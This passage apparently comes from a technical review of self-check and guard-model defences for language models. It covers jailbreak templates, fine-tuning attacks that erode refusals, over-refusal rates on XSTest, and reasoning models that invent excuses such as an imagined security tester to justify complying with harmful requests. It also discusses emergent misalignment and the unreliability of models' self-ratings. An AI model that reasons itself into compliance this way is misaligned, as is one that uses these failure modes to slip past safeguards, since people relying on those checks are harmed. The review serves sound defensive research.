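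The method needs little data. When trained on 500 examples, Qwen responded safely 89% of the time on a smaller set of tests, compared with 94% when trained on the full dataset and 49% without training. Llama Guard 3 both selected the training examples and judged these results, which may have favoured the trained models.

Reinforcement learning rewards the model for a safe draft as well as a safe final answer. Once the model stops drafting harmful answers, there is less for the check to catch, so the very low ASR is weaker evidence for the value of self-judgement than the supervised result. This version also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, even though it improved on XSTest. The refusal rate on these requests rose from 0.8% to 11.2% for Qwen and from 0.8% to 4.0% for Llama.

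The extra reasoning increased the time Qwen's supervised version took on a set of mathematics problems from 58 to 77 seconds. On harmful requests, it cut the time from 177 to 46 seconds because the model wrote short refusals instead of long harmful answers. A variant that skips the check for ordinary requests took 62 seconds on the mathematics problems.

The model writes its own reply after the check, so it can do more than refuse. Cao and colleagues' training data included 524 examples about self-harm with supportive replies. In 70% to 83% of comparisons on this subject, two judge models preferred the trained models' replies to those of the original models filtered by Llama Guard. A self-check that returns a fixed refusal cannot offer such support, although a provider could send blocked requests to a separate prompt for sensitive subjects.

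### Comparisons with guard models

A customer's fine-tuning cannot change a guard model's verdicts, but a guard may judge less well than a self-check. When Jiang and Pan combined Llama Guard with Booster, the combination let through about three times as many attacks as MetaDefense, even in the two cases where MetaDefense did worst on the aligned 3-billion-parameter models.

The comparison favours MetaDefense because Llama Guard, the part of the combination that judges text, was not trained on the experiment's data. Jiang and Pan's LLM-Classifier is also a separate model, but it was trained on harmful requests from that data and did better than MetaDefense in both cases. The difference is therefore probably due more to the training data than to any advantage of asking the answering model itself. A fairer test would fine-tune Llama Guard on the same requests.

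*SelfDefend* offers a better-controlled comparison, since its tuned checks and the first Llama Guard both use Llama-2-7B. Across ten attacks and four protected models, Llama Guard missed an average of 66.1% of the attacks, while the tuned checks missed 22.0% with the direct prompt and 18.4% with the intent prompt. Wang, Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to their prompts, which make the model extract the harmful aim instead of classifying the whole text. The training data also differed, so the prompts may not explain all of it. Llama Guard 3, which uses a newer base model, missed 26.3%.

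A guard can also fail because it receives the disguised request along with the response. In Cao and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 3 was both a filter and one of the judges. After it had filtered Llama-3.1-8B's responses to one set of PAIR prompts, it judged only 46% of the outputs safe. It must therefore have let through some responses that it later labelled unsafe, probably because it received the disguised request when filtering and the plain one when judging. *GuardReasoner* (2025) trains a guard model to reason before its verdict, but the result on these prompts was about the same, with 46% of outputs judged safe.

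### Tuned guards and newer general models

Newer general models may judge harm well enough to replace a specially trained guard. Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AdaGuard* on five public safety datasets and one of their own. Their guard, also called AdaGuard, reads a list of written policies with each request and gives a verdict on each policy. The table shows average F1 scores and time per example.

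| Judge | Tuned for moderation | F1 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Yes | 74.6 | 0.8 |
| WildGuard 7B | Yes | 78.7 | 1.4 |
| DynaGuard 8B, with reasoning | Yes | 83.9 | 6.7 |
| SafeGuard 20B, low reasoning | Yes | 90.5 | 8.1 |
| GPT-oss-20b | No | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Gemma-4-26b | No | 90.3 | 3.9 |
| AdaGuard, no reasoning | Yes | 89.3 | 2.6 |
| AdaGuard, reasoning when needed | Yes | 90.3 | 7.5 |

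Gemma-4-26b, given only a prompt, did much better than the older guards and matched the best version of AdaGuard. It was slightly ahead on the researchers' own dataset (88.8 to 88.2), even though they had built AdaGuard's training data by the same process as that dataset. Tuning still helped in the closest matched comparison, where SafeGuard, which appears to be OpenAI's safety-tuned version of GPT-oss-20b, scored 3.1 points more than GPT-oss-20b with low reasoning effort. But it scored 5.4 points less with high reasoning effort.

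AdaGuard's main advantage is its small size. It uses Gemma4-E4B, a much smaller model than Gemma-4-26b, and without reasoning it is faster and almost as accurate. The comparison does not include an untuned Gemma4-E4B, so it does not show how much of AdaGuard's accuracy comes from the tuning.

AdaGuard also learns when reasoning is worth the time. During training, the researchers compare its verdict after reasoning with its verdict on the same text without reasoning. They give a reward of 1.5 if reasoning corrects a wrong verdict and a penalty of 1.25 if it makes a correct verdict wrong. Reasoning every time raised the F1 score only from 89.3 to 89.7 and more than quadrupled the time.

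These results weaken the case for tuning a separate guard when a provider can afford a large general model. They are less informative about tuning a model that customers will fine-tune, because none of the judges in the comparison had gone through a fine-tuning attack.

### Scoring the text instead of a verdict word

All these guards put their judgement into a verdict, usually a single token. *Safety Reconstructed* argues that training on a verdict token encourages shortcuts, since a model can often predict the label from a few alarming words and ignore the rest. Its guard, LLaDA-Guard, reverses the task. The software supplies each label in turn and measures how well the model can predict the text under that label:

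$$s = \log P(\text{text} \mid \text{unsafe}) - \log P(\text{text} \mid \text{safe})$$

If $s$ is positive, the text is more likely under "unsafe" than under "safe". When judging a response, the model also reads the request, but only the words of the response count towards $s$. The logistic function turns $s$ into the probability of "unsafe". For example, if a text is eight times as likely under "unsafe" as under "safe", then $s = \log 8 \approx 2.08$ and the probability of "unsafe" is 8/9, or about 89%.

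That probability is correct only if safe and unsafe texts are equally common. If only 1% were unsafe, the same evidence would give a probability of about 7%. A provider would therefore have to adjust the score or the threshold for the share of unsafe texts in its traffic.

LLaDA-Guard uses a masked diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. It hides 15% of the words being judged, estimates how probable they are under each label, and repeats this with three different selections of words. An ordinary chat model reads from left to right and would need a different way to estimate the two probabilities, so a provider could not add this method to an existing self-check just by changing the question.

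LLaDA-Guard's average F1 score over six datasets was 84.9, compared with 84.8 for WildGuard and 82.8 for Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard was slightly better at ranking texts by risk. LLaDA-Guard had a clearer advantage in calibration, with an average expected calibration error of 8.8%, compared with 13.8% for Qwen3Guard.

LLaDA-Guard was also less easily misled by alarming words. On harmless requests such as how to kill a mosquito, it was right 87.9% of the time, compared with 80.2% for Qwen3Guard and 77.0% for WildGuard. Llama Guard 3 did better, at 94.8%, but missed more on the other datasets. Another test measured whether the request improperly influenced the verdict on a response. LLaDA-Guard's verdict changed in 6% of cases and WildGuard's in about 30%. Guards with separate prompts for judging requests and responses also largely avoided this problem, so a provider can reduce it without changing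 the kind of model.

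## Errors that remain after training

Training on the harmfulness question leaves a small error rate, but a provider applies the check to every request, and nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose a service receives one million requests, 1,000 of them harmful. The table compares two pairs of error rates for this service. The first pair comes from Phute and colleagues' test of Llama 2, which had not been trained on the question, judging its own responses with the question placed last. The second comes from Jiang and Pan's trained check on LLaMA-2-7B, tested on direct harmful requests and film reviews.

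| | Untrained Llama 2 | Trained LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 98% | 99.2% |
| False positive rate | 9% | 0.23% |
| Harmful requests caught | 980 | 992 |
| Harmful requests missed | 20 | 8 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 89,910 | about 2,298 |
| Share of blocked requests that are harmful | 1.1% | 30% |

The second check catches only 12 more harmful requests but blocks about 87,600 fewer harmless ones. (The two tests used different texts, so the difference is not a measure of what the training achieved.) Even with the better rates, seven in ten blocked requests are harmless. If $\pi$ is the share of requests that are harmful, the share of blocked requests that are harmful is

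$$\frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1 - \pi) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

With $\pi = 0.001$, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% before half of the blocked requests were harmful.

The 0.23% rate is also uncertain. It corresponds to two mistakes among the 872 reviews in the dataset's standard validation set, which Jiang and Pan appear to have used. With so few mistakes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03% to 0.8%, or roughly 300 to 8,000 false alarms per million requests.

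### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

Film reviews, news stories and mathematics problems rarely mention killing, poison or explosives, so a check that only reacts to alarming words could classify them all correctly. If 1% of the harmless requests in the example sound dangerous and the check blocks a fifth of those, that adds about 2,000 false alarms, nearly as many as the check produces on all the other requests together.

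XSTest, the set of safe prompts that often sound dangerous, is designed to expose this error. *CourtGuard* (2026) explains that XSTest pairs these prompts with unsafe ones that contain similar words, so a model has to judge intent to get both right. Some cases are debatable, such as requests for personal facts that might not be public.

In *Beyond the Prompt*, Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) tested several defences on LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion model, and measured refusals on ordinary questions and on XSTest's safe prompts. RPO and Self-Reminder add safety text to the prompt. ReFuse, the researchers' own method, combines two classifiers that take the model's activations as input.

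| Defence | Science, maths and code questions refused | XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 12.2% |
| RPO | 0.2% | 28.3% |
| Self-Reminder | 0.9% | 20.6% |
| ReFuse | 0.7% | 15.6% |

Of the three defences, RPO refused the fewest ordinary questions but the most XSTest prompts. A provider who chose a defence by its results on ordinary questions would therefore have picked the one that over-refused most. *Root Defence Strategies* (2024) found a similar weakness in a classifier that uses a model's activations. The classifier separated harmful from harmless requests well on every dataset except XSTest, where it classified some harmless prompts as harmful.

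Jiang and Pan did not test MetaDefense on XSTest. Their closest test used high-school chemistry questions as the customer's task for Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. Accuracy was 83.2% to 84.4% with MetaDefense and 82.8% to 84.2% without a defence, so the check cannot have blocked many of the questions. This is mildly encouraging because chemistry is closer to dangerous subjects than film reviews are, although exam questions seldom sound like requests for help with a crime.

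Other methods that train a model's judgement have had mixed results. Ding and colleagues' SDGO, which uses the model's verdicts as a training reward, raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusals on XSTest from 6% to 10%. Ordinary safety tuning raised them to 12%, only about five prompts more than SDGO, and Self-Reminder raised them to 26%. Cao and colleagues' training lowered XSTest refusals, perhaps because their data included harmless requests in the style of a jailbreak. If MetaDefense raises false alarms on harmless requests with alarming words, adding such requests to its training data might reduce them.

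These figures measure whether a model refuses, which is not quite the same as whether it judges a prompt harmful. The closest evidence on such judgements comes from guard models. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested several on XSTest and found F1 scores of 94.5 for WildGuard and 82.5 for the original Llama Guard. A model can therefore learn to classify these prompts well, but training on harmfulness labels does not guarantee it.

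### How far the stress tests go

Jiang and Pan also tested whether the check would fail against a stronger fine-tuning attack. In one experiment, they varied the share of harmful examples in the customer's file, and in another, they fine-tuned for up to 100 passes through the file instead of 20. Both used news classification and the prefix injection template. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR).

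| Model and attack | Ordinary safety tuning | Booster | MetaDefense |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, no harmful examples | 70.3% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, 10% harmful | 79.7% | 66.2% | 0.2% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, 30% harmful | 77.3% | 65.2% | 1.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, 20 passes | 41.4% | 59.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, 50 passes | 66.6% | 67.6% | 2.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, 100 passes | 74.3% | 71.2% | 2.4% |

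The first experiment is a weaker test of MetaDefense than it appears. Prefix injection already succeeded 70% of the time against ordinary safety tuning when the file contained nothing harmful, and raising the harmful share from 10% to 30% did not make the attack more successful. The experiment therefore shows little about how MetaDefense would respond to an attack that does become more successful with more harmful data.

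The longer fine-tuning is better evidence because it clearly damaged the other defences. It also tests whether the verdicts survive only because the provider makes many more updates than the customer. With 100 passes, the customer made 10,000 updates, about as many as the provider had made for this model, and MetaDefense's ASR barely changed. But the customer's learning rate was a fiftieth of the provider's, so the provider's updates were still much larger.

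Neither experiment used the template that worked best against the model it tested, which was role play for LLaMA-2-7B and refusal suppression for Qwen. Those templates would be the most likely to reveal a weakness after a longer or more harmful fine-tuning run.

A third experiment put misleading labels in the customer's file. Each harmful request began with a sentence calling it harmless, and each harmful response contained a similar sentence. The ASR against Qwen stayed at or below 0.2% for all three customer tasks, and accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points. This result supports the claim that these particular sentences did not mislead the check. Jiang and Pan conclude more broadly that the check does not depend on surface wording, but the requests were otherwise undisguised, and the check was best at catching direct requests.

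The sentences also appeared in the text being judged, not as answers to the check's own question. None of the experiments fine-tuned the model to answer that question wrongly. This is the most important omission, because such training would act directly on the verdict token, whereas the tested attacks could damage it only as a side effect. A provider could search uploaded files for its question, but the experiments don't show how many wrong verdicts in the training data would make the check fail.

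More generally, attackers can target the check as well as the answer, as Brown and colleagues demonstrated with an untrained self-check.

### One set of weights for two jobs

The benefit of adding a self-check to the model's own refusals depends on how often both fail on the same request. Suppose the check misses 5% of harmful requests and the model would comply with 10%. If the errors are independent, both fail on 0.5% of harmful requests. If the model complies with every request that the check misses, both fail on 5%. The separate error rates are the same in either case, so a provider has to measure how often the errors coincide.

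Ding and colleagues' measurements of untrained models show that sharing weights does not always make the two errors, labelling a disguised request harmless and complying with it, coincide more often than chance. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 33% of the disguised requests harmless and complied with 47%. If these errors were independent, they would have coincided for about 16% of requests, but they did so for 20.8%. For Qwen2.5-7B, independence would predict about 15%, and the actual figure was 13.8%.

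A fine-tuning attack is more worrying because it changes the weights that both jobs use. Jiang and Pan's tests of RobustKV, another defence that depends on the answering model's internal workings, illustrate the danger. RobustKV identifies tokens that receive little attention and deletes them from the model's stored intermediate results. It assumes that these tokens will include the harmful part of a disguised request. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) against RobustKV on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat.

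| Template | Without a fine-tuning attack | After a fine-tuning attack |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 0.7% | 57.7% |
| Prefix injection | 3.0% | 64.5% |
| Role play | 1.3% | 31.7% |
| Refusal suppression | 5.2% | 62.5% |

According to Jiang and Pan, RobustKV kept the harmful tokens because the attack had trained the model to pay more attention to them. The fine-tuning that taught the model to comply also removed the signal that the defence relied on. MetaDefense held up much better on the same model, but it too gets its signal from weights that the customer has changed.

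Using a separate judge avoids that problem but may not remove the blind spots. In a comparison on LLaMA-2-7B, Jiang and Pan used a second model to classify finished responses. Its attack success rate was 5.6% for role play and 3.5% for refusal suppression, compared with 6.4% and 3.1% for MetaDefense. Both defences did worst on role play. Jiang and Pan do not report whether the same requests got past both, and some of the recorded successes may be errors by the model that scored the outputs. Still, two models trained on similar examples can share a weakness even if they share no weights.

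### Reasoning that turns a refusal into compliance

A model that reasons before it answers can also override its own judgement that a request is harmful. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) studied models that developers had trained on harmless material to reason about mathematics, science or code. On 313 undisguised harmful requests, the attack success rate was below 5% for the original models and between 60% and 95% after the reasoning training. These rates include fairly mild harm, because the threshold for a successful attack was 2 on a scale from 1 to 5.

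In 20% to 60% of the successful cases, the model complied after generating its own justification for doing so. When one model was asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, its reasoning suggested that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, although nothing in the request indicated this. Other models treated a request as hypothetical or meant for a story. In more than 85% of these cases, the reasoning also correctly described the request as harmful or illegal.

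When Yong and Bach instead asked the models whether each request was safe or unsafe, the models labelled 95% to 99% of the requests unsafe. The test included no harmless requests, so it can't show whether the models would have labelled those unsafe too. If the judgements are reliable, a self-check could block nearly all of the harmful requests before the model began to justify them.

A check made after the model has started reasoning might do worse. Yong and Bach measured two directions in the activations of s1.1-7B, one for perceived harm and one for compliance. In an example about a website promoting white supremacy, perceived harm fell and compliance rose as the model wrote that the user might be curious or doing research. When the researchers strengthened the perceived-harm signal just after such a sentence, the model could return to refusing, so the loss of that signal seems to be part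 of why the model complies. These excuses may therefore influence the verdict of a check that reads the reasoning along with the request. Järviniemi and colleagues saw something similar in Mythos 5, whose answers about the maintainer became less accurate as the task went on.

A customer of a fine-tuning service who wants a better mathematics model could therefore weaken its refusals without uploading anything harmful, since 1,000 reasoning examples were enough to do so in the s1.1 models. Jiang and Pan's customers did fine-tune on school mathematics, but none of the models they tested was a reasoning model. Yong and Bach found that a version of s1.1-7B with only 50 examples of safety reasoning in its training data refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its reasoning ability. A provider could add such examples to a customer's file.

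### Asking a model about itself

A provider could also ask a fine-tuned model whether it has become harmful. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested this on three sizes of GPT-4.1. They fine-tuned the models on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. Such narrow training can make a model harmful on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. They then tried to reverse this effect by fine-tuning the models on correct answers or secure code.

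At each stage, the models rated themselves on scales such as harmless to harmful and honest to dishonest, without seeing examples of their own behaviour. Another model scored their responses to provocative prompts. The table gives averages over the three model sizes, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (most harmful).

| Fine-tuning data | Measured harm, before reversal | Measured harm, after reversal | Self-rating, before reversal | Self-rating, after reversal |
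|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Code | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

The original models had an average measured harm of 0.07 and rated themselves close to 0. Across 15 models, self-ratings and measured harm had a rank correlation of 0.79, so the ratings are informative about the effects of fine-tuning.

The self-ratings are less reliable as evidence that a model is safe again. After the trivia models' reversal, the self-ratings had returned about four fifths of the way to their original level, but measured harm had returned less than half way. The gap came mainly from the two smaller models, while the full-sized model's measured harm fell from 0.80 to 0.18. The harm scores are high partly because the researchers kept only the worst of ten responses to each prompt, which suits a test of what a model might do but exaggerates how harmful its responses usually are.

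A model could rate itself as harmful and still label a bomb request correctly, because self-ratings and self-checks measure different things. Both are limited, however, because fine-tuning can change a model's reports and its behaviour by different amounts. In Vaugrante and colleagues' smaller models, the self-ratings improved more than the behaviour did. Kabir and Tiganj found that supervised fine-tuning on harmful examples can also destroy a model's ability to judge requests. If a model rated itself as highly harmful after a customer fine-tuned it, that would be a good reason to investigate, but a low rating would not justify switching off the other safeguards.

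### Harm that takes expertise to recognise

Some harmful requests contain no alarming words. Choi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's assumed value to allow for risk, so hiding one could mislead lenders or investors. A model may judge the request harmless if it fails to recognise the term or the reason someone would hide a haircut.

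Choi and colleagues trained ExpGuard, a guard model, partly on specialist examples. Their test set contains 2,275 items from finance, medicine and law. The table compares average F1 scores on public safety benchmarks with scores on this set.

| Guard | Requests, public benchmarks | Requests, specialist | Responses, public benchmarks | Responses, specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 69.7 | 59.3 | 57.7 | 46.5 |
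| Llama Guard 3 | 78.9 | 71.1 | 66.8 | 84.2 |
| WildGuard | 84.2 | 84.4 | 78.8 | 77.4 |
| ExpGuard | 85.7 | 93.3 | 78.5 | 92.7 |

Among the general guards, WildGuard did about as well on specialist requests as on ordinary ones, and Llama Guard 3 did better on specialist responses than on ordinary ones. Older moderation services such as Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation tool failed most clearly, with F1 scores below 1 on the specialist set. Comparisons between sets are rough because F1 also depends on how many items in a set are harmful.

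Specialist training data helped mainly with requests. Without it, ExpGuard's score fell from 93.3 to 85.3 for requests but only from 92.7 to 92.0 for responses. An answer may spell out what the jargon in a request leaves implicit. If so, checking the response would be especially useful in specialist fields.

ExpGuard has an advantage in this comparison because Choi and colleagues built its specialist training data and the test set with the same process. GPT-4o wrote the harmful requests around technical terms, while the harmless ones came from turning Wikipedia articles into instructions. A guard trained on such data could learn to tell harmful requests from harmless ones partly by their writing style.

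The labels are also open to question, because three language models assigned them and authors with banking experience checked only the financial items. Agreement on those items was very high (a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 for requests and 0.98 for responses), but nobody with medical or legal expertise checked the rest. One example labelled harmful in the wider dataset is a question about making a risk-free profit by betting with several bookmakers, which the researchers note is not always illegal. Some apparent misses may therefore be reasonable disagreements about what counts as harmful.

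Choi and colleagues also found that some guards flagged more of the harmful specialist requests after an attack had disguised them. They suggest that these guards failed to detect the harm in the original requests and flagged the disguised versions because of their odd format. Brown and colleagues' models probably reacted to adversarial suffixes in a similar way.

All of these results concern separate guard models. A self-check might do better, because a model that can answer competently about haircuts must have learned what the term means, while a small guard may not have. If the model has not learned the term, its answer is also likely to be less useful to someone planning a fraud. The harder case is a model that can give useful help but does not connect the request with its likely victims. Asking whether the request is harmful might prompt that connection, but MetaDefense's training data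 consist of general instructions and ordinary harmful requests, which would give the model little training in making it.
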